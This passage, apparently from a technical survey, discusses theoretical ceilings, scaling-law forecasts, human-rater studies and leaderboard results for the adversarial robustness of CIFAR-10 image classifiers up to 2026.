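Trained classifiers fall far short of this limit. The best certified classifiers that Dai and colleagues found had a certified accuracy of 40% at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 1 and 20% at a size of 2. They also trained a network with TRADES on three classes (planes, birds and ships), with 1,000 images of each. At a perturbation size where the best possible accuracy was close to 100%, the network's accuracy under attack was not much above 40%, compared with 33% for always answering "plane". Larger networks helped only slightly.

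The result also shows that the ceiling of 67.49%, which corresponds to an estimated robust error of 32.51%, comes from the way the density estimate fills the space between the training images. If we apply Zhang and Sun's formula to the training images alone, without any bumps, it gives a ceiling of 100%, because blurring the images twice by 2/255 creates no overlap between classes.

A ceiling of 100% on a finite dataset is weak evidence about the ceiling on the whole distribution, because the best classifier can memorise the images. A larger sample might include a cat and a dog that are much closer together. On average, the best accuracy on a random sample is at least as high as on the whole distribution, since a classifier can adapt to the sample. The estimate by Dai and colleagues therefore tends to be too high, which is a safer error for a ceiling than being too low.

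*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) gives an idea of how much data it might take to learn the best robust classifier for the whole distribution. The paper proves that, with two classes and suitably regular densities, this classifier's boundary stays close to that of the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest errors when there is no attack. The distance between the two boundaries is at most proportional to ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners.

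Their theorem for finite datasets requires the number of images to grow roughly like ε^(−*Cm*), where *m* is the number of pixel values and *C* is between 1.5 and 3. For ε = 0.5 and *m* = 3,072, this is more than 10¹³⁸⁷ images even with *C* = 1.5. Fewer images may be enough, but the proof doesn't show this, so we can conclude little from this theory about a dataset of 50,000 images.

### Limits for other losses

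Dai and colleagues count errors, but most networks learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the limit to this loss and many others. For a finite dataset, its theorem replaces the search over all classifiers with a convex optimisation problem, in which every local optimum is also a global one.

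The choice of loss can change which classifier is best. Suppose that an image of a dog is close enough to images of a cat and a frog to conflict with both, but that the cat and the frog don't conflict with each other. Errors are fewest when the probability of a correct answer is 0 for the dog and 1 for the other two, which gives an accuracy of 67%. Cross-entropy gives an infinite penalty for a probability of 0, so the classifier that minimises it has probabilities of ⅓ for the dog and ⅔ for each of the others. Its average loss is 0.64, the lowest possible under attack.

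In small experiments, García Trillos and García Trillos obtained tighter lower bounds on the cross-entropy loss than the theory based on counting errors gives. Researchers can therefore compare a network's loss under attack with the lowest possible value of the loss it was trained to minimise.

### Extrapolating to 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated a ceiling from the performance of real networks. They adversarially trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a standard image network, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. The training sets contained 5 million to 100 million images from diffusion models and similar generators. They then fitted formulas to the results, including

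$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but *E* remains. *B* and *E* also depend on the quality of the generated images, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is 0 if their statistics match those of real images. The best generator had an FID of 1.65. With an FID of 0 and unlimited *N* and *D*, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 90% for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255.

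Within the range of the experiments, the formula accurately predicted the losses for two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. It also implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had used. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of the size scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder. The network that reached 73.71% used more computation and 300 million generated images.

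The 90% figure is much less certain because it lies far outside that range. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors. Their largest training run used a little over 10²¹ operations.

The formula also assumes that a floor exists, since it includes the constant *E*. Bartoldson and colleagues tried a simpler power law without this constant. For one generator, it predicts a loss of 0.50 after 10²⁵ operations, which is below the floors of 0.56 and 0.55 that their other two formulas give for the same generator. The measurements therefore don't establish that the loss must level off, or where it would.

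Even if the extrapolation is correct, it is a forecast for only one training method and one family of networks, unlike the theorem by Fawzi and colleagues. A better training method could exceed 90% without contradicting anything Bartoldson and colleagues proved.

### When people get it wrong too

To find out why accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. The people were right on about 64% of these images on average. Assuming the people and GPT-4 would also be right on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46% for the people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

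The researchers kept an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made the image look like another class. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate of human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

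The 90.46% figure is suggestively close to the forecast, but the two measure different things. The attack targeted the network, and images designed to mislead people could lower human accuracy further, as Gaziv and colleagues found with larger photographs. Three raters from the research team are also a very small sample.

The invalid images also do not prove that perfect robust accuracy is impossible, although Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that it is. If an attack makes a picture of a dog look like a cat, the benchmark still counts "dog" as the right answer, and a classifier could in principle give that answer by using details that people don't notice. Answering "dog" would force an error elsewhere only if a picture of a real cat were close enough for an attacker to turn it into the same image. Dai and colleagues found no pairs this close among the training images.

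The human study is better evidence of a conflict between matching human judgement and scoring well on this benchmark. A classifier that labels altered images as people do will lose points, so one that scores close to 100% would probably have to label some of them differently. The higher-scoring classifier would be more robust by the usual definition, but it is doubtful whether anyone should prefer it.

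### The best results by 2026

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 rose quickly at first and then more slowly. The figures up to 2024 are the best for each year on RobustBench, which lowers a network's score if an attack stronger than AutoAttack succeeds.

| Year | Best accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
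| 2024 | 73.71% |
| 2025 | 74.97% |

The 2025 result comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* by Wu, Song and colleagues. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, usually need more data than CIFAR-10 provides. Wu and colleagues added 50 million images from a diffusion model and trained for much longer than usual. Their largest network is also 95.76% accurate without an attack, two points higher than Bartoldson and colleagues' network. This supports the view that a scaling law for WideResNets does not set a limit for other designs.

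The leaderboard does not include the transformer. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the network by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place in June 2026. MeanSparse, a modified version of that network, had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification reduced its score to 73.10%.

The accuracy of 74.97% is about 15 points below the forecast of 90%. For ℓ2 changes of 0.5, the transformer reaches 86.06% under AutoAttack, while the best certified accuracy is 70.7%, by Chen and colleagues. The gap between the best accuracy under attack and the best certified accuracy is much larger for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. The only network on the leaderboard with a certified accuracy at that size dates from 2020. Its robust accuracy lies between the certified 32.24% and the 32.64% it reaches under AutoAttack, which is less than half the accuracy of the best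 networks under attack.
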